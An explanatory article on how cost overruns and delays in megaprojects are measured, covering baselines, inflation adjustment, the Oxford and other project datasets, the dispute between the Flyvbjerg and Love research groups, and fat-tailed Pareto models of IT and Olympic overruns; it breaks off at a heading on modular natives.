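# Cost overruns and delays in large construction projects, and what they imply for chip fabs and data centres

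## How an overrun is measured

On average, large construction and industrial projects cost more than their owners budgeted, and many open late. Those that cost roughly a billion dollars or more are called megaprojects, though some studies set a lower threshold. They include railways, dams, nuclear power stations, Olympic Games, factories that make semiconductor chips (fabs) and the largest data centres for artificial intelligence. Researchers have collected budgets and final costs for thousands of projects, and planners use these records to estimate what the next one is likely to cost. The percentage overrun a researcher calculates depends heavily on which budget they take as the starting point.

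The London Olympics of 2012 are a clear case. When London bid for the Games in November 2004, the gross estimate was £4.036 billion. Private money was to cover £738 million, which left £3.298 billion for the public sector. These figures come from the National Audit Office's *The budget for the London 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2007), a report by Britain's public spending auditor. In March 2007, less than two years after London won the Games, the government announced a public budget of £9.325 billion. After the Games a minister, Robertson (2013), told Parliament to expect a final cost of £8.770 billion, against a budget that by then stood at £9.298 billion. Official figures offer at least four starting points for that one final cost:

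| Starting point | Amount | Final cost compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for core Olympic costs, 2004 bid | £2.375bn | 269% over |
| Net cost to the public sector, 2004 bid | £3.298bn | 166% over |
| 2007 budget without its contingency | £6.578bn | 33% over |
| Full budget as it stood in 2013 | £9.298bn | 6% under |

A UK government news release, *London 2012 forecast to come in nearly £400 million under budget*, used the last row of the table. Hern (2012), in *London Olympics exceed initial budget by £6.52bn*, started from a bid figure of £2.4 billion, which matches the first row. In *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*, the planning scholars Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier (2016) called the under-budget claim false because the bid was the cost the hosts had given citizens and the Olympic committee.

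The bid is the better test of what people knew when they committed themselves, but the 166 percent figure partly reflects costs the bid left out. About £4.2 billion of the £6.0 billion rise in net cost between 2004 and 2007 was for contingency, tax (which flows back to the Treasury), and policing and wider security, none of which had a figure in the bid. Another £554 million came from the cost of managing the programme, which the bid had put at £16 million based on a small urban development agency. The 6 percent saving, by contrast, hides later cost growth. The National Audit Office's *The London 2012 Olympic Games and Paralympic Games* (2012) praised a construction programme finished "on time and within budget", but also counted around £1 billion of extra operational work that the 2007 budget had largely not covered. The contingency was big enough to pay for it.

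### Cost overrun and schedule slippage

The standard definition of a cost overrun is a simple ratio:

cost overrun = (actual cost ÷ estimated cost) − 1

A project with a budget of $100 million and a final bill of $150 million has an overrun of 50 percent. Some studies instead report the ratio of final cost to budget, 1.5, and newspapers sometimes write that such a project cost "150 percent of budget", which is easy to misread as an overrun of 150 percent. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, define actual cost as the capital cost in the accounts once the project is complete, and require budget and actual cost to be in the local currency and at the same price level. Both figures typically exclude interest on loans, so the extra interest on a late project does not count towards its overrun.

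Schedule slippage compares the time a project took with the time its owner planned, counting from the date of the estimate:

slippage in months = actual completion date − planned completion date

slippage in percent = (actual duration ÷ planned duration) − 1

Delays can also be measured in more than one way. High Speed Two (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. In 2020 the Department for Transport planned to open the full line between 2031 and 2036, and it now expects to open it between May 2040 and December 2043. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) gives the delay as around three to 13 years, because it compares the earliest new date with the latest old one, and the latest new date with the earliest old one. Comparing the two earliest dates gives about nine years, and comparing the two latest gives about seven. Trains should also start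 running on part of the line about four years before the full line opens, so the length of the delay depends on which opening counts as completion.

### The stages of an estimate

A baseline is the dated estimate that a researcher compares with the outcome. Most large projects have several. The first comes from an early study, in which engineers price a sketch using the average cost of similar work. The next comes from the business case, which compares the cost with the expected benefits and is often written in outline first and then in full. Later estimates date from the final investment decision, when a company's board or a government commits to build, and from contract award, when the owner signs with the firms that will do the work.

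Estimates usually rise along this path, partly because engineers learn more about what they are building and partly because someone notices what the last estimate left out. Both happened with HS2. *HS2 Explainer* (2020), published by HS2 Ltd, the company building the line, describes the 2013 budget as a basic outline design multiplied by average costs per kilometre. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the estimate rose by £12.6 billion in cash terms between 2011 and 2013, and £7.5 billion of that was for trains, which the earlier figure had not included. By November 2019 the estimate for the first phase was £31 billion to £40 billion, against available funding of £27.1 billion, all in 2015 prices (National Audit Office, 2020). The estimate was therefore 14 to 48 percent above the funding before main construction had begun. An owner who approves a project only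 after such corrections will report a smaller overrun than one who approves the same project from a sketch, even if the final bills are identical.

Kinder Morgan, the first owner of Canada's Trans Mountain oil pipeline expansion, estimated its cost at 5.4 billion Canadian dollars, as Canada's National Observer reported. The estimate rose to about $7.5 billion when the federal government decided to buy the project in 2018, $12.6 billion in 2020 and $21.4 billion in 2022 (The Tyee, 2022). The pipeline began commercial operations in May 2024, and Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer put its cost at $34.2 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, the overrun is 533 percent from the first estimate, 356 percent from the 2018 estimate, 171 percent from the 2020 estimate and 60 percent from the 2022 estimate.

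The right baseline depends on the question. Flyvbjerg and colleagues want to know whether decision makers had good information when they approved a project, so they measure from the formal decision to build, though some construction scholars dispute this choice. They accept contract award as the proper baseline for judging a contractor. They also concede that the formal decision often comes long after the real one, when the project is already past the point of no return, and that overruns measured from the real decision are typically much larger.

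Measuring from contract award usually gives a lower overrun because the award comes later. It can also overstate the overrun, since firms may bid low to win the work and recover the money afterwards. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) avoid that problem by measuring from the final investment decision, with inflation removed. Their dataset is the largest current one, with 11,011 projects of 23 types. They warn that using an early feasibility study as the baseline, or leaving inflation in, would produce significantly higher figures.

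### Current and constant prices

Current prices, also called nominal or cash prices, are the sums people pay, with no adjustment for inflation. Constant prices, also called real prices, restate those sums in the money of one chosen year. If prices have risen 10 percent since that year, a payment of $110 today counts as $100.

Over a long project, the correction for inflation can be large. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) calculates Olympic overruns in both current and constant prices, counting venues and the running of the Games but not general infrastructure. London 2012 overran by 108 percent in current prices and 76 percent in constant ones. For the 1984 Sarajevo Winter Games, held in a country that went through hyperinflation, the figures were 1,257 percent and 118 percent. Budzier and Flyvbjerg regard only the constant-price figure as a fair comparison,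 because Olympic bids contain no allowance for future inflation. If a budget does contain one, an analyst can fairly compare the budget with the cash spent, and the overrun then includes any error in the inflation forecast.

Official announcements often mix the two. In May 2026, the British transport secretary's *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (Alexander, 2026) put the cost of HS2 at £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion, a range that adds cash already spent to future work at recent prices. Compared with the 2020 estimate of £35 billion to £45 billion, which was in 2019 prices, the cost appears to have risen by 151 percent at the low end and 128 percent at the high end. The report also gives the new range in 2019 prices, £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion, which is a rise of 103 percent at the low end and 83 percent at the high end.

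Even in constant prices, the size of an overrun depends on which price index is used. When builders' wages and materials rise faster than consumer prices, adjusting with a consumer price index leaves the extra rise in the overrun, while adjusting with a construction index removes it. If a shortage of electricians has pushed up their pay, the construction index therefore leaves out part of what the shortage cost.

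### One project, several overruns

The size of an overrun depends on both the baseline estimate and the adjustment for inflation, as a hypothetical factory shows. Its owner publishes a business case in January 2018, takes the final investment decision in January 2020 and awards the main contract in January 2021. The cost estimate at each stage covers the same building and uses that year's prices. The factory opens in January 2027, after the owner has spent $4.5 billion, unadjusted for inflation. The price index is 100 in 2018, 110 in 2020 and 112 in 2021, and averages 125 over the years of spending, so the final cost in 2018 prices is 4.5 ÷ 1.25 = $3.6 billion.

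| Baseline | Estimate, prices of that year | Estimate, 2018 prices | Overrun with inflation | Overrun in constant prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business case, 2018 | $2.00bn | $2.00bn | 125% | 80% |
| Final investment decision, 2020 | $2.75bn | $2.50bn | 64% | 44% |
| Contract award, 2021 | $3.36bn | $3.00bn | 34% | 20% |

Measured from the final investment decision, for instance, the constant-price overrun is 3.6 ÷ 2.5 − 1, or 44 percent. For the same building and invoices, the owner could truthfully report an overrun of 20 percent and a critic one of 125 percent.

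The measured delay also depends on the baseline. Suppose the factory opens in January 2027, and the planned opening was January 2024 in the business case, January 2025 at the investment decision and January 2026 in the contract. The factory is then 36, 24 or 12 months late, which is 50, 40 or 20 percent of the time planned at each stage for reaching opening.

### Averages and percentiles

Researchers who have measured many projects in the same way can summarise the overruns with a mean or a median. The mean is the sum of the overruns divided by their number, and the median is the middle value. For the ten Summer Games with usable records, Budzier and Flyvbjerg report a mean overrun of 195 percent in constant prices and a median of 121 percent. Much of the gap comes from Montreal in 1976, which overran by 720 percent. Without Montreal, the mean falls to 137 percent and the median to 115 percent.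 The median is a better guide to a typical project, but a government that pays for many projects also needs the mean, because its total bill includes the largest overruns.

The 80th percentile is the value that 80 percent of projects do not exceed. For those ten Summer Games it is roughly 266 percent, the figure for Barcelona in 1992. Planners also use percentiles for budgets and dates. A P50 budget has a 50 percent chance of being enough, and a P80 budget has an 80 percent chance. The UK government's *The Economic Case for HS2 Cost and risk status report* used P50 figures, with £19.4 billion for the first phase in 2011 prices. If planners have judged the odds correctly, half of all projects with P50 budgets will overrun, so some overruns are not a sign of a bad estimate. An overrun that also exhausts a generous contingency is stronger evidence of a bad estimate than one that only exceeds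 a P50 budget.

### Expensive and over budget

An expensive project does not necessarily have a large overrun. In 2022 dollars, the 2008 Beijing Games cost $8.3 billion, compared with $7.1 billion for the Montreal Games. Beijing's overrun was only 2 percent, although Budzier and Flyvbjerg note that the official accounts probably understate what it spent. The 1980 Lake Placid Winter Games cost only about $0.5 billion but overran by 324 percent. The size of an overrun depends on the estimate as much as on the building work. An owner can avoid an overrun by setting a large budget, and a cheap, well-run project can still have a large one if its first budget was unrealistic.

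An overrun shows how wrong an estimate was, so past overruns can help correct the next estimate. Taking the outside view means judging a plan by how similar plans turned out instead of by its own details, and reference class forecasting is the formal method based on this approach. A planner taking the outside view of a new Summer Games would start with the overruns at earlier Games, where every host with usable accounts overspent.

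## How far costs overrun, by type of project

In June 2026, Flyvbjerg and colleagues published a dataset of 11,011 public and private projects of 23 types, including the Olympic Games. The projects come from 126 countries, and most finished in this century. Their total value is $4.97 trillion in 2025 prices, an average of about $450 million each, which is well short of a megaproject. Averages by type range from $35 million to $19.5 billion.

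The researchers took their figures from owners' accounts and from public documents such as auditors' reports and academic studies. They rejected interviews, questionnaires and newspaper articles as unreliable, and left out any type with fewer than ten projects. These are the results for 12 of the types, measured from the final investment decision in constant prices:

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | Share with overrun above 50% |
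|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 17% |
| Oil and gas | 116 | 31% | 20% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

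The average overruns for the other 11 types lie between those for solar and nuclear power. Among them, electricity transmission averaged 8 percent, pipelines 14, fossil-fuel power stations 18, bridges 26, tunnels 36 and defence projects 52. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors think solar and wind farms do well because builders assemble them from many copies of a standard part, while a nuclear plant is largely a one-off.

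The ranking of project types depends partly on the measure. IT projects have a higher mean cost overrun than buildings, but a smaller share of them overrun by more than 50%. A few IT projects with enormous overruns pull up the mean.

An average over the whole dataset is a poor guide to construction, because almost half of the projects are in IT. The figures for the 23 types imply a mean overrun of 51 percent for all 11,011 projects, and 31 percent without IT. The median overrun for all projects is close to zero, because only 5,596 of them, just over half, cost more than their estimates. Those that overran must have cost about twice their estimates on average, or more if the others came in well below theirs.

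Earlier summaries of the Oxford data sounded much worse. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a book by Flyvbjerg and Gardner, reported that 91.5 percent of projects go over budget, over schedule or both, and that the mean cost overrun is 62 percent. The first figure includes projects that were late but cost no more than planned, so it is compatible with half of all projects keeping to their budgets.

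### Industrial megaprojects

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were studying very large projects long before the Oxford group. *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988) examined whether 52 civilian projects, costing between $500 million and more than $10 billion in 1984 dollars, met their goals for cost, schedule and performance, and whether they did worse than smaller ones. Much of its advice concerned matters outside engineering. It advised sponsors to study the legal, cultural and especially the political setting while still defining the project, and to train managers to watch that setting as closely as their own organisation. It also advised them to ask whether a project really needed new technology.

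Edward Merrow, the first author, later moved to Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a firm that compares companies' planned projects with past ones before the final investment decision. Its records come from project teams, who answer thousands of questions about their work. Merrow's *Industrial Megaprojects* (2011) draws on more than 300 projects with budgets above $1 billion in 2010 dollars. Of these, 65 percent failed to meet their business objectives, and as many as 75 percent failed in some industries. According to the publisher's description of the second edition (2024), over half of megaprojects still have very poor results.

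Merrow told Oil & Gas IQ that he counts a project as successful if its cost grew by less than 25 percent in real terms, it slipped by less than a year and it produced more or less what its owner had planned. The failure rate of 65 percent is therefore not the share of projects that overran, since a project can succeed with a 20 percent overrun or fail on budget because the plant does not work properly.

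In *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects*, Merrow found that only 22 percent of megaprojects in oil and gas production succeeded, compared with about half of those in other industries such as chemicals, minerals and refining. The failed oil and gas projects had an average real cost overrun of 33 percent, measured from the final investment decision. If the successful ones came in on budget on average, the mean overrun for all the oil and gas megaprojects was about 26 percent. That is close to the 31 percent in the Oxford dataset, which uses the same baseline and also removes inflation. The agreement is reassuring because the two groups collected their records in different ways, though the Oxford sample is not limited to megaprojects.

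Large oil and gas projects seem to overrun far more than small ones. According to Offshore's *Mega-field developments require special tactics, risk management*, 14 offshore megaprojects cost an average of 46 percent more than the estimate their owners had authorised, or $11.8 billion more in total. Smaller field developments exceeded their estimates by about 2 percent. In 2003, Merrow had also found that most offshore projects of $300 million to $600 million succeeded, while about half of those above $1 billion failed. An average for oil and gas projects of all sizes could therefore be too low for the biggest ones and too high for the rest.

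### Roads, railways and hospitals

The best comparison for public works is the *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), which the Boston Consulting Group prepared for the government of Victoria, Australia. It covers road and rail projects that cost more than US$500 million, and hospitals, schools and prisons that cost more than US$250 million, in 14 countries outside Australia. The consultants started with a commercial database, then spent more than 500 hours checking it against government documents, industry reports and the press.

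Transport projects in the review overran by 28 percent on average, and hospitals, schools and prisons by 16 percent. The consultants counted a project as over budget only if it exceeded its estimate by more than 5 percent. The 53 percent of transport projects that did so overran by 59 percent on average.

The review and the Oxford dataset overlap for three broad types of project:

| | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | Victorian Government |
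|---|---|---|
| Estimate compared | At final investment decision | At first public commitment |
| Prices | Constant | Current |
| Roads, mean overrun | 15% | 23% |
| Rail, mean overrun | 39% | 35% |
| Buildings, mean overrun | 58% | 16% (hospitals, schools and prisons) |

Governments usually announce a project and its price before finishing the design. The review's baseline is therefore generally the earlier one, and its overruns should be larger for the same projects. Leaving inflation in could raise them further, although the consultants assumed that the original budgets had allowed for it. The figures for roads fit this expectation, but those for rail are close to each other and differ slightly in the opposite direction.

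The two figures for typical overruns on buildings are far apart, at 16 and 58 percent, and both differences in method should have produced the opposite result. The two samples probably contain different buildings. Almost all of the review's hospitals, schools and prisons with cost data were in the United States, Britain or Canada, where builders have put up many of each before. Anyone choosing between the two figures should first find out which sample's buildings are most like the planned one.

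Within transport, overruns also depended on the type of work. Rail projects with tunnels overran by 48 percent on average and those above ground by 22 percent. For roads, the figures were 35 and 21 percent. The average for all railways is therefore a poor guide for one that runs mostly underground.

The review also found that the largest projects overran most often. Of the 13 transport projects above 5 billion Australian dollars, 77 percent overran, compared with 54 percent of those between half a billion and a billion. But the consultants sorted projects by final cost. A project budgeted at $3 billion would join the top group if it ended up costing $6 billion, but not if it stayed on budget. The effect of size would look smaller if they had sorted by original budget.

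National averages vary widely too. The 57 American transport projects in the review had a mean overrun of 23 percent. Only a third of them overran, but those exceeded their budgets by 79 percent on average. Italian projects averaged 62 percent, mainly because of a few high-speed railways. Australian averages are among both the lowest and the highest. The review cites a 2013 study by Peter Love and colleagues that found a mean overrun of 12 percent in Australian transport projects, and a study by the Grattan Institute, a Melbourne think tank, that found a mean of 52 percent. The consultants attribute such differences partly to baselines and partly to the size and type of the projects each team chose.

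### The dispute over baselines and samples

Love also co-wrote the harshest attack on the Oxford figures, *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018). It criticised the 2002 paper in which Flyvbjerg and two co-authors first set out their data and method. That paper covered 258 transport projects, of which 86 percent overran, and the mean overrun was 28 percent. Much of the criticism was of the paper's claim that overruns came from optimism and deliberate misrepresentation, but Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also rejected the numbers themselves.

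They argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and that researchers should start from the budget at contract award. They pointed out that no international standard sets how detailed an estimate must be when an owner decides to build, so they considered it meaningless to compare the accuracy of estimates across countries. They also called the sample unrepresentative and too small, objected that much of it came from other people's studies, and wanted the data made public.

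Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied the same year. They defended using the decision to build as their baseline, noting that auditors and governments in several countries use it too. They agreed that no standard governs how detailed an estimate must be. They also agreed that their sample was unrepresentative, as they had written in 2002. They had included every project with reliable data, since no one can draw large projects at random from a complete list. They regarded their use of other people's studies as ordinary meta-analysis, which pools results from earlier research.

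The argument about sample size was less useful than either side suggested, because the projects in the 2002 paper were not a random sample. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui calculated that the paper needed 383 projects instead of 258. That is roughly the textbook number for estimating a percentage to within five points, but the textbook formula assumes random sampling. Another 125 projects chosen because they had records would not have made the sample representative. Flyvbjerg's side answered that any sample is large enough once the results are statistically significant. Significance makes chance an unlikely explanation for a result, but projects with available records may still differ from the rest.

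The critics cited five studies of American state highways as larger and more reliable. The reply gives good reasons to reject most of this comparison. The highway projects cost between about $1 million and $5 million on average, while those in the 2002 paper averaged $349 million. All five studies measured overruns from contract award, and some measured individual contracts instead of whole projects. The Utah researchers deliberately included every project with an unusually large overrun, and one Florida team studied only projects that were both late and over budget. Another Florida team started from all 3,130 projects that the state's transport department completed between 1998 and early 2006, so its sample did not depend on who chose to share records. But cheap road contracts in one state are weak evidence about railways and dams.

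A longer argument concerned the Grattan Institute's work, which Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had quoted to show that most Australian projects finish close to their announced costs. Of the 51 projects the institute's researchers checked by hand, 65 percent overran, and the mean overrun was 52 percent. Of the 542 projects in a consultancy's database, 34 percent overran, and the mean was 24 percent. The researchers had no early cost estimates for 68 percent of their projects and assumed that these had no early overruns. They conceded that overruns might be larger than they had reported. They also removed 56 projects from the consultancy's data whose overruns exceeded any in the hand-checked set. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors objected strongly, and with good reason, because removing the worst tenth of the projects makes the average look better than it is, unless the figures are mistakes.

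Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui answered in 2019 with a third author, Lavagnon Ika, who had asked project supervisors to rate 161 projects on a seven-point scale. Flyvbjerg's group replied in *On De-bunking "Fake News" in the Post-Truth Era* (2019) that supervisors tend to remember results as better than they were. The group also pointed out that Ika had counted four of the seven ratings as success, so random answers would have produced more successes than failures. It said its critics had ignored 13 of the 14 statistical errors it had listed in 2018 and quietly corrected the other.

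The newer Oxford data support the critics on one point. *Make or Break* objects that researchers concentrate on overruns and neglect projects whose costs fall, and almost half of the 11,011 projects in the data finished at or below their estimates. IT projects do not account for all of these. At least 979 IT projects overran, because that many exceeded their estimates by more than 50 percent, so at most 4,617 of the 5,651 other projects overran. That is 82 percent, and the true share is probably a good deal lower. The finding that 86 percent of projects overrun may still hold for large transport projects, but it does not hold for projects in general.

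### What the choice of baseline explains

For the hypothetical factory in the previous section, measuring from contract award instead of the investment decision more than halved the overrun. In real projects, the effect depends on when costs rise. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) separates cost growth before construction from growth during it. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors wrote in their 2018 reply that for many projects the largest overruns come early. A study that starts at contract award misses that early growth, and one that assumes it was zero, as the Grattan researchers often did, understates the total overrun.

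Part of the early growth pays for changes to the project. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* points out that a project with a large overrun almost always differs somewhat from the one first costed, because its planners revised the design along the way. A manager may say with some justification that the owner got a better building for the extra money, but the board that approved the first budget still has to find that money, and all the usual definitions count the increase as an overrun.

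Baselines probably also explain some of the very high figures in older research. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) mentions a 1973 study with an average overrun of a little over 50 percent, and a 1987 review of about 3,500 projects in which overruns generally ranged from 40 to 200 percent. Both came before 1990, when, according to Flyvbjerg's group, researchers began measuring overruns from the decision to build and in constant prices. The older figures could be higher because they were measured from earlier estimates or because they included the high inflation of the 1970s.

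Other differences have little to do with the baseline. In one of Love's own studies, 55 of 58 Australian transport projects (95 percent) overran even though he measured from contract award. That is a higher share than in the 2002 paper, which used an earlier baseline. The gap between 16 and 58 percent for buildings is the opposite of what the difference in baselines would predict. The baseline also does not appear to explain why nuclear plants in the Oxford dataset overran by 120 percent and solar farms by 1 percent, since the same definition applies to both.

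The critics' point about the detail of estimates also complicates comparisons between project types, because some owners have finished much more of the design than others when they take the final investment decision. The Victorian review notes that private owners typically commit later than governments, when they know more about the design and have more of their approvals. They also find it easier to cancel late. Mines and solar farms could therefore overrun less than railways partly because of when their owners decide. This timing seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between solar and nuclear power, but the published averages cannot separate its effect from that of project type.

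### Which projects are missing

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors believe that their figures are too low, because the projects they know about are probably better than average. In 2018 they gave four reasons:

- Owners who keep good records are likely to manage well in other ways.
- Keeping track of costs may itself help managers control them.
- Managers with bad results have a motive to withhold them.
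- Managers who do share can pick the estimate and the final cost that look best together.

All four are plausible, and the last is a real risk when most projects have several budgets. But some of the data come from public documents, where the bias could run the other way, because auditors and academics have good reason to study projects that have gone badly wrong. In the Utah and Florida highway studies, for example, researchers chose projects because they had overrun, although the Oxford group excluded those studies. The group also found the same patterns across different kinds of source, which is evidence against a large bias from auditors' choices. The sample as a whole could still overstate or understate overruns.

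Unfinished projects are missing from the data. The Oxford researchers measure costs up to the day a project goes live, so a plant abandoned halfway has no final cost to include. Samples of recent work also favour quick projects, since slow ones that started at the same time are still under construction. The Victorian consultants began with about 5,300 possible projects, of which 1,504 were complete. Of the 566 completed projects in their chosen countries, they dropped a third because too little information had been published about them.

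Some project types have very few records. The 2 percent of solar farms with overruns above 50 percent is one farm out of 41, and a second would have doubled the share. Even if the 41 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be as high as 13 percent, which is above the 10 percent for roads. The average for nuclear waste storage is also uncertain because it is based on only 25 projects, so a single one that costs 11 times its budget adds 40 percentage points to the mean. A single project has much less effect on the average for roads, which is based on more than 2,000 projects, but that average has also changed. The Victorian review quotes a 2016 paper in which Flyvbjerg put the average overrun at 24 percent for roads and 40 percent for rail. A decade later, the rail figure is almost the same and the road figure has fallen to 15 percent, so the newer records must include many roads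 with smaller overruns.

Outsiders cannot check most of these figures. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted the data published, and Flyvbjerg's side agreed in principle but said that owners often insist on confidentiality agreements. IPA's records come from companies' own project teams, which raises similar difficulties. The Victorian review lists every project it covers, so readers can see which hospitals and railways are in the sample and look for mistakes. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors rejected the consultancy database behind the Grattan study partly because nobody had independently verified it, but readers also have to take the Oxford research's underlying records on trust. The 2026 table does not divide its 186 buildings into offices, hospitals or concert halls, and a planner cannot do so without the records.

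## Extreme overruns and fat tails

An average overrun may not resemble the overrun on any individual project. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 IT projects and found a mean cost overrun of 27 percent, but one in six projects overran by an average of 200 percent. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the mean, so the other five in six must have come in about 8 percent under budget on average. A manager who added 27 percent to every budget would have given most projects money they did not need and left the worst ones far short.

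*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found a similar pattern in public-sector IT. The typical project had no cost overrun, but 18 percent overran by more than 25 percent. If costs had followed a bell curve, or any other distribution with thin tails, nearly 99 percent of projects would have cost between 30 percent less and 25 percent more than their budgets. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes are much more common than on a bell curve.

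### The Pareto law

The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto law. Let X be a project's final cost divided by its estimate, so that X = 1.5 means an overrun of 50 percent. For any x above a starting point m, the law gives the probability of a worse result:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^alpha

The starting point matters because most real distributions follow the law only in their upper part. Alpha measures how quickly large overruns become rare, and a smaller alpha means a fatter tail. Each time x doubles, the probability falls by the same factor, 2^alpha, whereas on a bell curve that factor would keep growing.

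| Alpha | Share of the tail above 2m | Share above 10m | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 51% | 10.7% | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1.3 | 41% | 5.0% | 4.3m | Infinite |
| 1.7 | 31% | 2.0% | 2.4m | Infinite |
| 2.63 | 16% | 0.2% | 1.6m | Finite |

When alpha is above 1, the mean is m × alpha ÷ (alpha − 1). At 1 or below, it is infinite. When alpha is exactly 1, half of the projects in the tail cost between m and 2m, a quarter between 2m and 4m, an eighth between 4m and 8m, and so on. Each band has half as many projects as the one before, but they cost twice as much, so each of the infinitely many bands adds the same amount to the mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the St Petersburg lottery as the most famous example of an infinite mean. It pays $2 with a probability of one half, $4 with a probability of one quarter, $8 with a probability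 of one eighth, and so on without end. Its expected payout is infinite, but few people would pay more than $20 to play.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Doubling a cost quadruples its square, so the variance is finite only if the probability of exceeding a given cost falls by more than three quarters each time that cost doubles. This requires an alpha above 2.

Any sample has a finite mean, but if the true alpha is 1 or less, that mean never converges as researchers add projects, because eventually they add one with an overrun large enough to shift it. If alpha is between 1 and 2, the sample mean does converge, but often too slowly to be very useful.

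Researchers estimate alpha from the largest values in a dataset. In the Hill method, which Chen and Wang describe, they take the k largest values, divide each by the smallest of the k, average the logarithms of these ratios and take the reciprocal of that average. They often set k between 1 and 5 percent of the sample, so even in a large dataset the estimate is based on relatively few projects, and it can change with k.

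### IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) collects records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from American federal agencies and the rest from companies. Both an estimate and a final cost were available for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its owner had estimated, but the mean overrun was 80 percent. The largest percentage overrun was on a software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, roughly 280 times as much. That one job adds 6 percentage points to the mean.

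The researchers then fitted a Pareto law to the overruns. When the tail started at 1.0, which includes every project that overran, alpha was 2.2. The best fit started at 2.0, which includes the 495 projects that more than doubled in cost, and had an alpha of 1.3. For starting points between 7.1 and 18.8, alpha fell below 1. The published alphas are one higher than those given here because the researchers define the exponent differently.

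With an alpha of 1.3, the mean is finite but hard to estimate precisely. The formula implies that projects whose costs more than double end up at 8.7 times their estimates on average. When the researchers repeated the fit on 5,000 random resamples of their data, alpha averaged 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Those projects would average 15 times their estimates if alpha were 1.15, one standard deviation lower, and 5.6 times if it were 1.55, one standard deviation higher.

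Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist, because alpha is below 1 for some of the starting points they tried. That is a strong conclusion to draw from very few projects. If the best fit is roughly right, only about 100 of the 4,677 projects cost more than 7.1 times their estimates. Whether a mean exists also depends on the far end of the distribution, and they tried starting points as high as 45 but report alphas below 1 only up to 18.8.

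The case for a fat tail of some kind is much stronger. The main alternative to the Pareto law was the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the overrun follows a bell curve. The lognormal also has a long upper tail, but its mean and variance are always finite. Two tests rejected the lognormal for these projects, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, and did not reject the Pareto law. The tails also looked similar for small, medium and large projects. However, "large" meant the top third of a sample whose average estimate was $6.6 million, so that group must begin below $20 million. Projects of that size are weak evidence about a $20 billion project.

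Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that chain reactions cause the extreme overruns. They simulated IT systems of 300 components. About half the components had no links to others, while one was linked to 75 and another to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran by up to 280 times its cost, and that overrun spread undiminished along the links. The results had a Pareto tail but otherwise looked little like real projects. Roughly one run in six ended above 29 times its budget, whereas only about one real project in ten doubled its budget or worse. Chain reactions can evidently produce a fat tail, but the simulation is not evidence that they produced the one found in real projects.

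### The Olympics and regression to the tail

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020), in *Regression to the Tail*, fitted probability distributions to the cost overruns of the 19 Olympic Games between 1960 and 2016 that had usable records. The mean overrun was 172 percent and the median 118 percent. No thin-tailed distribution fitted the data. A lognormal distribution and Pareto distributions with alphas of 1.2 to 1.7 both fitted, and a statistical comparison did not show which type fitted better. The paper's abstract describes the mean as infinite, but alphas in this range imply a finite mean and an infinite variance, as the main text states.

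The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. By the paper's calculation, the expected overrun is about 170 percent under the lognormal, 259 percent under one Pareto law and 746 percent under another. Nineteen Games are too few to decide between the curves, because the top 5 percent of the sample is a single event, Montreal in 1976.

The paper's title plays on regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The statistician Francis Galton's example was that very tall parents usually have children shorter than themselves. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use "regression to the tail" for the expectation that an overrun larger than any so far will eventually occur. Records are eventually broken under a bell curve too, but by small margins. Under a Pareto law with an alpha of 1.7, a Games that broke Montreal's record of 8.2 times its estimate would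 have a 31 percent chance of exceeding 16.4 times, double the record. In the IT study, where alpha was 1.3, the expected largest overrun grows in proportion to the number of projects raised to the power of 0.77, so doubling the sample should raise the maximum by about 70 percent.

The paper attributes the fat tail in Olympic cost overruns partly to the terms of hosting. A host guarantees to cover any overrun, cannot easily withdraw and has to be ready by a fixed date, so it deals with most problems by spending more. The paper advises cities to bid only if they can accept a 20 percent risk of costs tripling or worse. That figure looks too low, because costs at least tripled in six of the 19 Games, or 32 percent (Montreal, Lake Placid, Barcelona, Lillehammer, Sochi and Rio), and the paper's lognormal curve implies a similar risk.

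### Modular natives

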